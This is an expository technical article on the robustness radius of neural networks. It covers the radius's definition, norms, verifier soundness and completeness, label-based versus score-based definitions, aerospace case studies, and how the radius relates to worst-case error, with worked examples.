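# Robustness radius for a fixed output tolerance: computing the largest input perturbation a model can safely take

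## Networks, perturbations and what a verifier answers

A robustness radius is the farthest a model's input can move, in any direction, before the output can change by more than a stated tolerance. Engineers want this number when a model's input comes from instruments with measurement error. For example, a neural network might estimate the charge left in a lithium-ion battery from voltage, current and temperature readings, all of which contain some noise. The robustness radius is how much noise there can be before the estimate could change by more than, say, 5%.

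There are two ways to measure robustness. One is to fix the output change at 5% and find the largest input noise that cannot change the output by more than that, which gives a robustness radius. The other is to fix the noise, at 1% say, and find the largest output change it can cause, which gives the worst-case error. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) takes the second approach, but bounds an average instead of the worst case. For a given input perturbation, its measure suggests an upper bound on the network's mean squared error that holds with high probability.

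Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, tested the battery case. They fixed the noise level and the output tolerance, then checked only whether the estimate stayed within the allowed 5% of the true charge at 100 consecutive time steps. With noise of 1% of the mean on every input feature, they proved that it did at all 100 steps. With 2.5% noise, they could not prove it at any step. With noise on a single feature, they proved it at all 100 steps even at 10%.

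The zero at 2.5% means only that safety was not proved, because their method can prove safety but cannot disprove it. The true limit may lie well above 1%. They centred the band on the battery's actual charge, whereas a robustness radius centres it on the model's estimate for the undisturbed reading. A model that is badly wrong to begin with can therefore still have a large radius.

Pal and colleagues use ε for the tolerated output change, while most work on classifiers uses it for the size of the input perturbation. Below, δ is always the input perturbation size and τ is the output tolerance.

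### A network as a piecewise linear function

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common choice in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z). It keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit is "active" in the first case and "inactive" in the second. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a function f from one list of numbers to another.

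As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, the network only computes weighted sums and adds constants, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When a unit switches, the output follows a different linear function, and the two meet without a jump. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) uses the standard description of the network as a continuous piecewise linear function, with the input space divided into linear regions.

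Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network as their running example. It has one input, two ReLU units and one output, and it computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. Changing one weight makes it more instructive:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 4 · max(0, −x)

The output is x for positive x and −4x for negative x. Suppose the input is 1, so the output is also 1, and the tolerance τ is 2. As the input increases, the output reaches 3 at x = 3, a distance of 2 from the original input. As the input decreases, the output first falls to 0, then rises four times as steeply and reaches 3 at x = −0.75, a distance of 1.75. The radius is therefore 1.75, and it is set by the direction in which the output first falls.

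Real networks are harder to follow by hand than two units, because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, a result of Montúfar and colleagues that *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) cites. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked have 300 ReLU units each, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Networks with smoothly curved activations have radii too, but most verification methods assume ReLU networks, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity note in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025).

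### Norms, balls and units

With a single input, distance is obvious. With several inputs one has to choose a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one length. Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, sets out the three in common use:

- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
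- L∞ ("L-infinity") takes the largest single change and ignores the rest.

If one reading rises by 3 and another falls by 4, the L1 distance is 7, the L2 distance is 5, and the L∞ distance is 4.

The ball of radius δ around an input is the set of all inputs at distance δ or less. With two readings, the L2 ball is a disc, the L1 ball a diamond and the L∞ ball a square. The L∞ ball suits sensors because it allows each reading to be off by up to δ independently of the others. In high dimensions, the same perturbation can have very different lengths under the three norms. Shifting each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image by δ produces a perturbation with L∞ length δ, L2 length 28δ and L1 length 784δ. Comparing two radii for the same network therefore requires knowing which norm each one uses.

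Units matter just as much, because any distance over mixed quantities depends on how they are scaled. In raw units, an L∞ ball of radius 1 around a battery reading allows an error of one degree, which hardly matters, and an error of one volt, which is roughly a quarter of a lithium-ion cell's voltage. Pal and colleagues scaled the noise by the mean, and another common choice is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. Images have a milder form of the same problem, because pixel values run from 0 to 255 in some papers and from 0 to 1 in others. In the 2016 conference paper *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues disregarded perturbations larger than 20 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about 0.078 on the 0-to-1 scale.

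The size of ball worth checking depends on the application. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, warns that a negligible ball reveals little about the network and that a very large one contains inputs so different from the original that a different output is reasonable.

### Real-valued outputs and labels

A regression model returns a quantity, such as the charge in a battery or the amount of injected fuel in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020). A tolerance is the natural specification for these models because only large changes in the output are harmful.

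A classifier also computes real numbers, one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A final softmax function often turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. One can set a tolerance on the scores or probabilities, for instance that the probability of the top class may not change by more than 0.1, or look only at the predicted label.

A change in the scores can stay within the output tolerance and still flip the label, or exceed the tolerance and leave the label the same. If the top two scores are 2.1 and 2.0, a tiny change can flip the label. If they are 9 and 1, the first can drop to 5 without changing it. Most published experiments use the label condition, which accepts any change in the output that leaves the predicted label the same. The resulting label radius does not limit how far the scores can move.

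Both conditions say that if the input lies in one set, then the output lies in another, a form that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states in general. The input set is the ball of radius δ around x. For a real-valued output, the output set is the interval from f(x) − τ to f(x) + τ. For a label, it is the set of all lists of scores in which the original class still has the highest score.

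### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier is a program that decides, or tries to decide, whether a statement of this form is true. Researchers compare such programs in a yearly competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe what each task contains: a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output, and a time limit. Three results are possible. "Safe" means that no input in the region breaks the output condition. "Unsafe" comes with a counterexample, a concrete input that does break it. "Unknown" means the verifier gave up or ran out of time. (The competition's own files say "unsat" for safe and "sat" for unsafe, because each task describes the counterexample, and a safe network is one for which no such input exists.)

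All three answers are possible for the V-shaped network. With the input still at 1 and τ at 2, outputs from −1 to 3 are acceptable. For δ = 1.5, the input ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 and the output from 0 to 2.5, so the correct answer is "safe". For δ = 2, the input −1 gives an output of 4, so the correct answer is "unsafe", with −1 as the counterexample.

Now suppose a verifier saves computation by bounding each unit separately. For δ = 1.5, it bounds the first unit by 2.5 and the second by 0.5, which gives an output bound of 2.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 4.5. This bound is valid, but the output never reaches it because the two units peak at opposite ends of the range. Since 4.5 exceeds the limit of 3, the verifier has to return "unknown" even though the correct answer is "safe". *FAME* (2026) describes this as the normal failure of methods that over-approximate, whose bounds enclose every real output but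 are too loose to prove a true property.

A verifier is sound if its answer "safe" is always true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides between "safe" and "unsafe". The fast verifier above is sound but incomplete, as is the method Pal and colleagues used on the battery. Definitions of "complete" vary between papers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, requires the verifier to produce a counterexample whenever one exists. Szász and colleagues require only that it return "true" for every true property. By that weaker definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and reports "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though it is not sound.

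In practice, a verifier may not have enough time to settle a query. In the main track of the 2026 competition, where time limits were often a few minutes or less, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (about 94%), finding 1,982 safe and 1,182 unsafe.

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. Ladner and colleagues list wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, from a single case for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a newcomer with a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The scoring reflects how seriously the field takes wrong answers, with 10 points for a correct answer and a 150-point penalty for an incorrect one. Rounding in the deployed network can also make a verifier's answer wrong. Szász and colleagues proved that soundness for a network that computes with exact real numbers does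 not guarantee soundness for the deployed version.

An "unsafe" answer is much easier to check than a "safe" one, because anyone can run the counterexample through the network and look at the output. So when two tools in the competition give different answers, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. There is no such quick test for a "safe" answer, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs of safety as a longer-term goal.

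### Attacks can refute but not prove

An attack is a program that only searches for counterexamples. The standard one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most worsens the output, and pulls it back if it has left the ball. Attacks are fast and work on networks far too large for a complete verifier. If an attack finds a counterexample, the ball is unsafe, and the radius can be no larger than the distance to that counterexample. If it fails, the ball may still contain a counterexample that the search missed.

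This can happen even on the V-shaped network with δ = 2. A search that starts just above 1 climbs to the edge of the ball at x = 3, where the output has changed by exactly 2, which is allowed. If it starts just below 1, it moves down to x = 0, where the change is 1, and stops because one more small step would make the change smaller. The counterexamples all lie between −1 and −0.75, which is a sixteenth of the ball, so ten random guesses miss them more than half the time. Counterexamples are far rarer in images, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that random sampling near an image is an inefficient way to find them.

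SoundnessBench, one set of tasks in the 2026 competition, is designed to catch verifiers that wrongly return "safe". Its makers planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has difficulty finding. SobolBox, a competition entrant that relies purely on search, returns "safe" when its samples stay far enough from a violation. Its author calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 of them and counted only two errors of any kind. For most tasks, however, nobody knows the true answer in advance, so a false "safe" usually comes to light only when another tool finds a counterexample.

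The question of the smallest harmful perturbation came out of attacks. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers change their label on slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest such alteration with an approximate optimiser. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that, on some datasets, the human eye cannot tell adversarial examples from the originals. Bastani and colleagues turned the smallest alteration into a measure called pointwise robustness, which is the L∞ distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label.

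They also showed why the measure should not depend on any one attack. They retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples from the older optimiser, and the new network was more robust when measured with that optimiser but not when measured with their own method. Their method was still a search, and they restricted it to the linear region around each input to keep it fast, so the distances it finds can overstate the true minimum.

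## The definition of the radius and its difficult cases

Take a model f with a single output, an input x0, a norm and an output tolerance τ. A distance δ is safe if no input within δ of x0 changes the output by more than τ. The robustness radius is the supremum of the safe distances:

r(τ) = sup { δ ≥ 0 : |f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ τ for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ }

The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that no member exceeds. If the set has a largest member, that member is the supremum. The set of all numbers below 0.5 has no largest member, but its supremum is 0.5. If every distance is safe, the radius is infinite.

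Distance 0 is always safe, because the only input at that distance is x0 itself. If δ is safe, every smaller distance is safe too, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Every distance below r(τ) is therefore safe, and every distance above it is unsafe.

Equivalently, r(τ) can be defined using the inputs that change the output by more than τ. It is the distance from x0 to the nearest such input or, if none is nearest, the largest distance that they all exceed.

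Call the following small network Model A:

f(x) = x + 3 · ReLU(x − 1)

Below x = 1 the second term is zero, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of input. Above x = 1 it rises by 4. Let x0 = 0, where the output is also 0, and let τ = 2. As the input increases, the output reaches 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 1.25. As the input decreases, the output reaches −2 at x = −2. The radius is the smaller of the two distances, 1.25. An estimate from the slope at x0 alone would be 2, which is too large because the output at x = 2 is 5. The radius also need not be proportional to the tolerance. Doubling τ from 1 to 2 increases the radius only from 1 to 1.25.

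If a model is continuous at x0, the robustness radius is above zero for every output tolerance τ above zero, because continuity means that for every such tolerance, some input distance above zero is safe. The radius measures how large that distance can be.

### Changes that land exactly on the limit

Every distance below r(τ) is safe, but r(τ) itself may not be. If the model is continuous and r(τ) is finite, then r(τ) is safe too. If an input exactly r(τ) from x0 broke the tolerance, some slightly closer inputs would also break it, by continuity, which is impossible because all smaller distances are safe. ReLU networks are continuous, so a finite r(τ) is their largest safe distance. In Model A, the output at x = 1.25 is exactly 2, which is within the tolerance.

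If a model's output jumps, there may be no largest safe distance. Suppose the output is 0 for x below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, with x0 = 0 and τ = 0.5. Every distance below 0.5 is safe because the output does not change. At 0.5 it changes by 1, twice the tolerance. The radius is therefore 0.5, even though 0.5 itself is not a safe distance (the supremum is not attained). Decision trees have jumps like this, and so do networks that round their output and the predicted labels of classifiers, which switch at the boundary between two classes.

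Replacing "within δ of x0" by "closer than δ to x0" would make 0.5 a safe distance in this example, but the radius would still be 0.5. The choice between "at most" and "less than" on the input side never affects the radius. On the output side it can make an enormous difference. Consider the clipped function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

which is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Let x0 = 0 and τ = 1. However far the input moves, the output never changes by more than 1, so the radius is infinite. If the change had to be less than 1, then x = 1 would already be a violation and the radius would be 1.

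The two conventions disagree here only because the tolerance equals the function's maximum. With τ = 0.99 both give a radius of 0.99, and with τ = 1.01 both give infinity. For continuous models they differ only at tolerances where the radius jumps, so a surprising radius is worth recomputing with a slightly different τ. The conventions can also disagree on probabilities when τ = 1. No probability can change by more than 1, so every classifier has an infinite radius at that tolerance if a change of exactly τ counts as safe, as it does from here on.

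Rounding causes a related difficulty for verifiers. In earlier editions of the verification competition, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small numerical margin. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a query without a counterexample can gain one when the conditions are loosened. One tool could then prove safety while another returned a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly in the region. A tool whose counterexample met the output violation condition only to within 0.0001 still received its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise a tool that had answered "safe".

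### Labels or scores: three definitions by Katz and colleagues

For classifiers, one also has to choose what counts as a change in the output. As a follow-up to their work on Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, compared three definitions:

- Label-based local robustness: every input within δ of x0 receives the same label as x0.
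- Global robustness: for any two inputs in a region that are at most δ apart, the score of each label differs by less than ε.
- Score-based local robustness: for every input close enough to x0, as measured by δ, the score of each label differs from its value at x0 by less than ε.

Their ε is the output tolerance τ. The score-based local definition therefore applies the condition that defines r(τ) to every score at once, except that it counts a change of exactly τ as a violation. This matches their solver, which looks for an input where some score changes by at least τ.

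Katz and colleagues saw two drawbacks in the label-based definition. It covers only one input at a time, and someone has to choose δ for each input. An input deep inside a class should have a large safe distance, while a tiny distance may be acceptable for an input near a boundary. Global robustness avoids both problems by using one δ and one ε for a whole region, but it is much harder to prove because the solver has to handle two copies of the network over a large region. Their solver could handle several hundred units for local robustness but only a few dozen for global robustness. They therefore recommended the score-based local definition for the time being, preferring it to the label-based one because it is easier to apply to any input, including those near a boundary.

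A classifier with two scores, x and 1 − x, shows how the label radius and the score-based radius differ near a decision boundary. Its label changes at x = 0.5, so the label radius is 0.3 at x0 = 0.8 and 0.01 at x0 = 0.51. At x0 = 0.5 the scores are tied and the label radius is zero, because whichever label the tie produces, an arbitrarily small move in one direction produces the other. With τ = 0.1, the score-based radius is 0.1 at all three inputs, because each score changes by the same amount as x.

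Any classifier with continuous scores that uses more than one label has inputs where the top scores tie, so a label radius of zero is not a sign of a defect. For the same reason, no ordinary classifier can be robust in the label-based sense at every input. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that such robustness would require a strip between any two classes where either label is acceptable, and that only very artificial functions have one.

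*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples in which label-based and score-based definitions disagree. Suppose a network gives an image a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small disturbance lowers this to 49%, the label may flip to 9 although the output has barely changed. If the disturbance raises it to 91%, the label stays the same although the network has become far more confident for no good reason. A label-based check fails the network in the first case and passes it in the second, while a score-based check with a tolerance of 10 percentage points does the opposite.

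They also measured how often the two conditions hold. They trained small networks on images of clothing and traffic signs, and used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images from each set. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.1, and each score, on a scale from −100 to 100, by up to 10. One clothing network, trained to keep its score changes small, met the score condition on 65.8% of the images but provably kept the correct label on only 2%. Another, trained with a stricter condition, met the score condition on every image and kept the correct label on 34%.

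Such a large gap is possible because a tolerance of 10 guarantees an unchanged label only when the top score leads the next by more than 20. If every score changes by at most τ, the difference between two scores can shrink by at most 2τ. On many of these images, the lead must have been 20 or less.

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding label-based conditions where possible, because they can be contradictory. If two training images with different labels are less than 2δ apart, an image halfway between them would need both labels. This supports Katz and colleagues' preference, but three points count against it.

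The score-based definition does not address the first drawback they listed, because it also covers only one input at a time. They acknowledge this and leave open how to choose the inputs.

Using an output tolerance also adds a second number, τ, that somebody has to choose. Casadio and colleagues rate the label-based condition as the easiest to interpret because it has no such number. Choosing τ is especially awkward for raw scores because their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights and constants in the last layer by 10 leaves every label the same, but the radius for τ = 2 drops to what it was for τ = 0.2. Score-based radii for two classifiers are therefore hard to compare unless their scores have a common scale.

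The label radius is better when someone acts on the label alone. If a collision-avoidance network switches its advice from a left turn to a right turn, the aircraft turns the other way, even if the scores barely changed. The score-based radius is better for finding out how smoothly a model responds.

### The label radius as a shrinking margin

The label radius fits the general definition once one chooses the right output. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) defines the margin of a prediction as the difference between the largest and second-largest scores. To follow it as the input moves, keep the original class c fixed and subtract the best score among the others:

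m(x) = (score of c at x) − (highest score of any other class at x)

The label stays the same as long as m(x) is above zero, so the label radius is a robustness radius for the margin with tolerance m(x0). Only decreases in the margin count, since an increase cannot change the label. An exact tie matters only in special cases like the clipped function, where the margin falls to zero and goes no lower.

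The tolerance therefore varies with the input. It is 0.1 when the top two scores are 2.1 and 2.0, and 8 when they are 9 and 1. For the classifier with scores x and 1 − x, the margin at x = 0.8 is 0.6 and changes by 2 per unit of input, so the label radius is 0.3, as found above.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the label radius of a two-class linear classifier is the margin divided by the size of the weights. Suppose the classifier computes 3a + 4b − 5 from two readings and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if negative. At a = 3 and b = 4, the result is 20. In the L2 norm the weights have length 5, so the label radius is 20/5 = 4. In the L∞ norm both readings can fall by δ at once, which lowers the result by 7δ, so the label radius is 20/7, or about 2.9. If the same formula served as a regression model with τ = 2, its L∞ radius would be 2/7, or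 about 0.29. Unlike the label radius, which depends on the input's distance from the boundary, the regression radius of a linear model is the same at every input.

Deep networks have no such simple formula, but a Lipschitz constant L gives a lower bound on the label radius. Moving the input by some distance changes each score by at most L times that distance. In the L∞ norm, the label cannot change within a distance of m(x0)/(2L), because the top score can fall by at most L times the distance while another rises by at most the same amount. With a margin of 8 and L = 20, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.2. The true label radius may be much larger, since few inputs produce the fastest possible change.

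The label radius is called the "robust radius" in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) and the "maximal safe radius" in *When to Trust AI* (2023). It is also called the "critical epsilon" and, from the attacker's point of view, the "minimum adversarial distortion". *When to Trust AI* describes it both as the distance to the decision boundary and as the largest safe distance. These are the same number, but if a tie at the boundary counts as a change of label, a perturbation of exactly that size can be unsafe, as with the step function.

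Some definitions compare the model's output with the true label instead of with its original prediction. A misclassified input then has a radius of 0, even if no perturbation would change the prediction. Brau and colleagues use "robustness radius" for any distance within which a classifier is robust, not only the largest, and call a classifier certifiable if a program can return a positive radius for a given input. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness* calls a proved lower bound on the largest safe distance a "certified radius".

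### Choosing a tolerance

A regression model outputs a number rather than a class label, so someone has to decide how much change in the output is acceptable. An absolute tolerance, such as 2 units, is the same for every prediction. A relative tolerance, such as 5% of the prediction, suits quantities that range from small to very large, but it approaches zero as the prediction does.

Airbus combined the two. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, studied networks that predict 81 stress values in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. The networks stand in for slow physical simulations, so that engineers can plan maintenance around what each aircraft has been through. The rule is that when every load moves by up to 5% of its own value, each predicted stress may change by:

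- up to 1 in either direction, if the original prediction is at most 10 in size;
- up to 5% of the original prediction, if it is larger.

A prediction of 4 may therefore move between 3 and 5, and a prediction of 100 between 95 and 105. The engineers call this rule the "bow tie". Plotted against the prediction, the permitted range has a constant width in the middle and widens on both sides.

Where the two parts meet, the tolerance drops from 1 at a prediction of 10 to 0.5 just above it, and it returns to 1 only when the prediction reaches 20. Two almost identical inputs with predictions of 10 and 10.1 can therefore have very different radii, even if the network responds to disturbances in the same way at both. A tolerance of 0.5 in the middle band would remove the jump. Ducoffe and colleagues took the values from experts on aircraft structures and expect those experts to refine them.

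The rule fixes the input perturbation at 5%, so it gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a radius. If the percentage is allowed to vary, the radius is the largest value at which the output limits still hold. The norm is then a scaled L∞ norm, which divides the change in each load by the load's own size. A load of exactly zero cannot change under this norm, so the radius does not cover errors in that load.

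The written rule permits a change exactly at the limit, but the solver's encoding counts it as a violation, which is the more cautious choice.

A distance is unsafe if even one of the 81 outputs can violate its limits. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, combines all the limits into one function, which returns the largest amount by which any output exceeds its upper limit or falls below its lower one. If this value is zero or less for every input in the region, all 81 outputs are within their limits. The radius for the whole model is the smallest of the 81 individual radii, so adding an output can lower it but never raise it.

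Collins Aerospace has published a similar case, a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical parts such as bearings. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) expresses the network's requirements, including stability and monotonicity, as properties that a verifier can check. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) notes that stability here has a meaning specific to the application and differs from stability in control theory. In a joint project, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, used the estimator to show how formal methods could support certification.

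*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the tasks based on this estimator. In the robustness tasks, between 2 and 16 inputs move by between 5% and 40%, and the benchmark's property files contain the limits on the estimate. Letting fewer inputs move reduces the possible combinations of errors, so the radius stays the same or grows.

The other Collins tasks have output requirements that are not tolerances. The monotonicity tasks shift inputs steadily in one direction, by between 5% and 20%, and check whether the estimate moves in the expected direction. Another group of tasks requires the estimate to lie in a predetermined range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. That output range does not depend on the model's output at x0. Casadio and colleagues argue for using the model's own output as the reference when robustness is the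 goal, because a check against the true answer mixes accuracy with robustness.

The tolerance can also grow with the distance moved, so that an input at distance d may change the output by at most L times d. Casadio and colleagues call this Lipschitz robustness. It is stricter than allowing a change of Lδ anywhere in the ball, because it allows less change for smaller movements. None of their networks satisfied it on any image. L is also hard to choose sensibly, and Casadio and colleagues ask what it would mean for two lists of probabilities to be at most twice as far apart as two images. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks a drone controller against a less strict condition around each point in the training data.

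### The origin of the name

The term "robustness radius" goes back at least to 2004, when Ali, Maciejewski and colleagues used it in *Measuring the Robustness of a Resource Allocation*. They studied how to divide a set of applications among several computers when estimates of how long each application will run are inexact. They defined the robustness radius as the largest Euclidean distance by which the estimates can be off, in any direction, before some measure of performance leaves its permitted range.

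Suppose the slowest computer has four applications and should finish after 100 seconds, and the plan may overrun by 30%. The computer then has 30 seconds to spare. The smallest perturbation in the L2 norm that uses up this time adds 7.5 seconds to each application, which gives a radius of 15. The radius for each computer is its spare time divided by the square root of its number of applications. A second computer with 16 applications that should finish after 90 seconds has 40 seconds to spare under the same 130-second limit, but its radius is only 10 because more small errors can add up. Ali and colleagues take the smallest radius as the robustness of the whole plan, which is 10 here. When they generated 1,000 random plans for 20 applications on five computers, some had very similar finishing times and similarly balanced loads but very different robustness.

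They also proposed combining disturbances in different units, such as seconds and bytes, by dividing each kind by the radius it has when it varies alone, which makes it unitless. But if performance depends linearly on k kinds of disturbance, the combined radius is always 1/√k, so a fragile system and a sturdy one get the same value.

Their formula measures the distance to the nearest point where performance equals its limit, whereas r(τ) depends on where the output first exceeds that limit. For Model A, both give 1.25. For the clipped function with τ = 1, their formula gives 1, but r(τ) is infinite. For the step function, their formula gives no answer because no input changes the output by exactly 0.5.

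Disturbances that come in whole steps, such as the number of failed computers, might never land exactly on a limit, so Ali and colleagues used the last values before a violation in that case. If any three computers can fail without breaking the limit but some group of four cannot, their radius is 3. The supremum of the safe distances is 4, because every distance below 4 includes only failures of up to three computers, though 4 itself is not safe.

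## How the radius differs from worst-case error

The worst-case error at a distance δ is the largest output change that any input within δ of x0 can cause:

ω(δ) = sup { |f(x) − f(x0)| : ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ }

If the model is continuous, some input in the ball produces this largest change, so the supremum is a maximum. The worst-case error is zero at δ = 0. It never falls as δ grows, because a larger ball contains every input in a smaller one.

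Model A from the previous section is f(x) = x + 3 · ReLU(x − 1), with x0 = 0. Its worst-case error within distance δ of x0 is δ when δ ≤ 1 and 4δ − 3 when δ > 1. At δ = 1.25 the error is 2, which matches the radius r(2) = 1.25.

### Two ways to read one curve

For any continuous model, ω(δ) ≤ τ exactly when δ ≤ r(τ). The proof is short:

- If ω(δ) ≤ τ, no input within δ changes the output by more than τ, so δ is a safe distance. It cannot exceed r(τ), which is the supremum of the safe distances.
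- If δ ≤ r(τ), then δ is safe, because for a continuous model every distance up to the radius is safe, including a finite radius itself. So ω(δ) ≤ τ.

Both ω and r can be read from the same curve on a graph with distance on the horizontal axis and output change on the vertical axis. Reading up from a chosen δ gives ω(δ), and reading across from a chosen τ gives r(τ). The function r is a generalised inverse of ω rather than an ordinary one because it cannot always recover δ from ω(δ).

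The radius does not always recover δ from ω(δ) where ω is flat. The clipped function from the previous section rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so its worst-case error at x0 = 0 is δ for δ ≤ 1 and 1 after that. At δ = 2 the worst-case error is 1, but the radius for τ = 1 is infinite, not 2. All distances in the flat stretch share the same worst-case error, and the radius is the upper end of that stretch. The rule that ω(δ) ≤ τ exactly when δ ≤ r(τ) still holds.

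The rule can fail where ω jumps. For the step function from the previous section, the worst-case error jumps from 0 to 1 at δ = 0.5. With τ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5, but ω(0.5) is 1, which exceeds the tolerance. The rule holds at every other distance. The radius curve would be the same if the output jumped just after x = 0.5 instead of exactly there.

Except at such single points, the full curve of either the radius or the worst-case error determines the other. For a continuous model, ω(δ) is the smallest tolerance whose radius is at least δ. A single value is far less informative. For example, ω(1) = 1 implies that the radius for a tolerance of 2 is at least 1, but that radius could be 1.01 or a million.

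### How the measures can rank models in opposite orders

Let Model B be g(x) = 1.5x, also with x0 = 0. Its worst-case error is 1.5δ and its radius is τ/1.5.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω(1) | 1 | 1.5 | A |
| ω(1.5) | 3 | 2.25 | B |
| r(1.5) | 1.125 | 1 | A |
| r(2) | 1.25 | 1.33 | B |

Model A has the lower worst-case error at δ = 1, but Model B has the larger radius for τ = 2. Their worst-case error curves cross at δ = 1.2, where both models have an error of 1.8. Below the crossing Model A is better on both measures, and above it Model B is. The two measures rank the models differently only when δ is below 1.2 and τ is above 1.8, or the reverse.

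Suppose a project has both a noise limit D and a tolerance T. A continuous model passes if ω(D) ≤ T, which is the same as D ≤ r(T). If one model passes and another fails, the one that passes has both the smaller worst-case error at D and the larger radius at T. The two measures can rank a pair of models differently only if both models pass or both fail.

Models A and B show both cases. With D = 1 and T = 2, both models pass. Model A has the smaller worst-case error, so it is more accurate at the expected noise, but Model B has the larger radius, which leaves more room for unexpected noise. With D = 1.5 and T = 1.5, both fail. Model B now has the smaller worst-case error, so its output is off by less at full noise, but Model A has the larger radius and stays within the tolerance up to a slightly higher noise level.

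### Units, prior knowledge and computation

A radius is in input units, so an engineer can compare it directly with the accuracy on a sensor's data sheet, while worst-case error is in output units and can be compared with an error budget. If two battery models estimate charge from different sensors, their radii are in different input spaces and there is usually no fair way to compare them. Their worst-case errors can be compared, with each computed at the rated noise of its own sensors, because both are errors in the estimated charge. If two models use the same sensors but one estimates charge and the other temperature, their worst-case errors are in different units, but their radii can be compared once each output has a sensible tolerance.

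Computing a worst-case error requires knowing how large the noise can be, whereas computing a radius requires knowing how much output change is acceptable. Deciding whether either result is good enough requires both numbers.

Worst-case error is usually simpler to compute than the radius, because it takes one maximisation over a fixed ball. The radius takes a search over balls of different sizes, or an optimisation that minimises the distance itself. If there is a formula for the worst case, however, one can set it equal to the limit and solve for the distance. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, does this for a beam that rests on supports at both ends and carries an uncertain load. If the expected load per metre is w, but the actual load may differ by up to h anywhere along the beam, the largest bending moment on a beam of length L is (w + h)L²/8. For a 4-metre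 beam with an expected load of 100 newtons per metre, this is 2(100 + h) newton-metres. If the beam fails above 500 newton-metres, setting 2(100 + h) equal to 500 gives a radius of 150 newtons per metre.

Neural networks have no such formula. With a verifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", the worst-case error ω is no easier to find than the radius r, since finding ω means trying several tolerances at one distance and finding r means trying several distances at one tolerance. Ben-Haim (2010) notes in his FAQ that a technique for finding a worst case is often equivalent to one for finding the largest tolerable uncertainty.

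### Worst-case error in practice

Katz and colleagues checked their score-based condition on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks at five arbitrary inputs, fixing the distance δ at 0.018 and varying the tolerance. The times below are for one machine. The last column follows from the answers, where ω is the largest possible change in any single score.

| Input | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.02 | τ = 0.03 | ω(0.018) |
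|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe, 5 s | unsafe, 7,548 s | safe, 38,161 s | from 0.02 to below 0.03 |
| 2 | safe, 1,272 s | safe, 989 s | safe, 747 s | below 0.01 |
| 3 | safe, 460 s | safe, 480 s | safe, 400 s | below 0.01 |
| 4 | unsafe, 17 s | safe, 774 s | safe, 512 s | from 0.01 to below 0.02 |
| 5 | safe, 1,479 s | safe, 1,115 s | safe, 934 s | below 0.01 |

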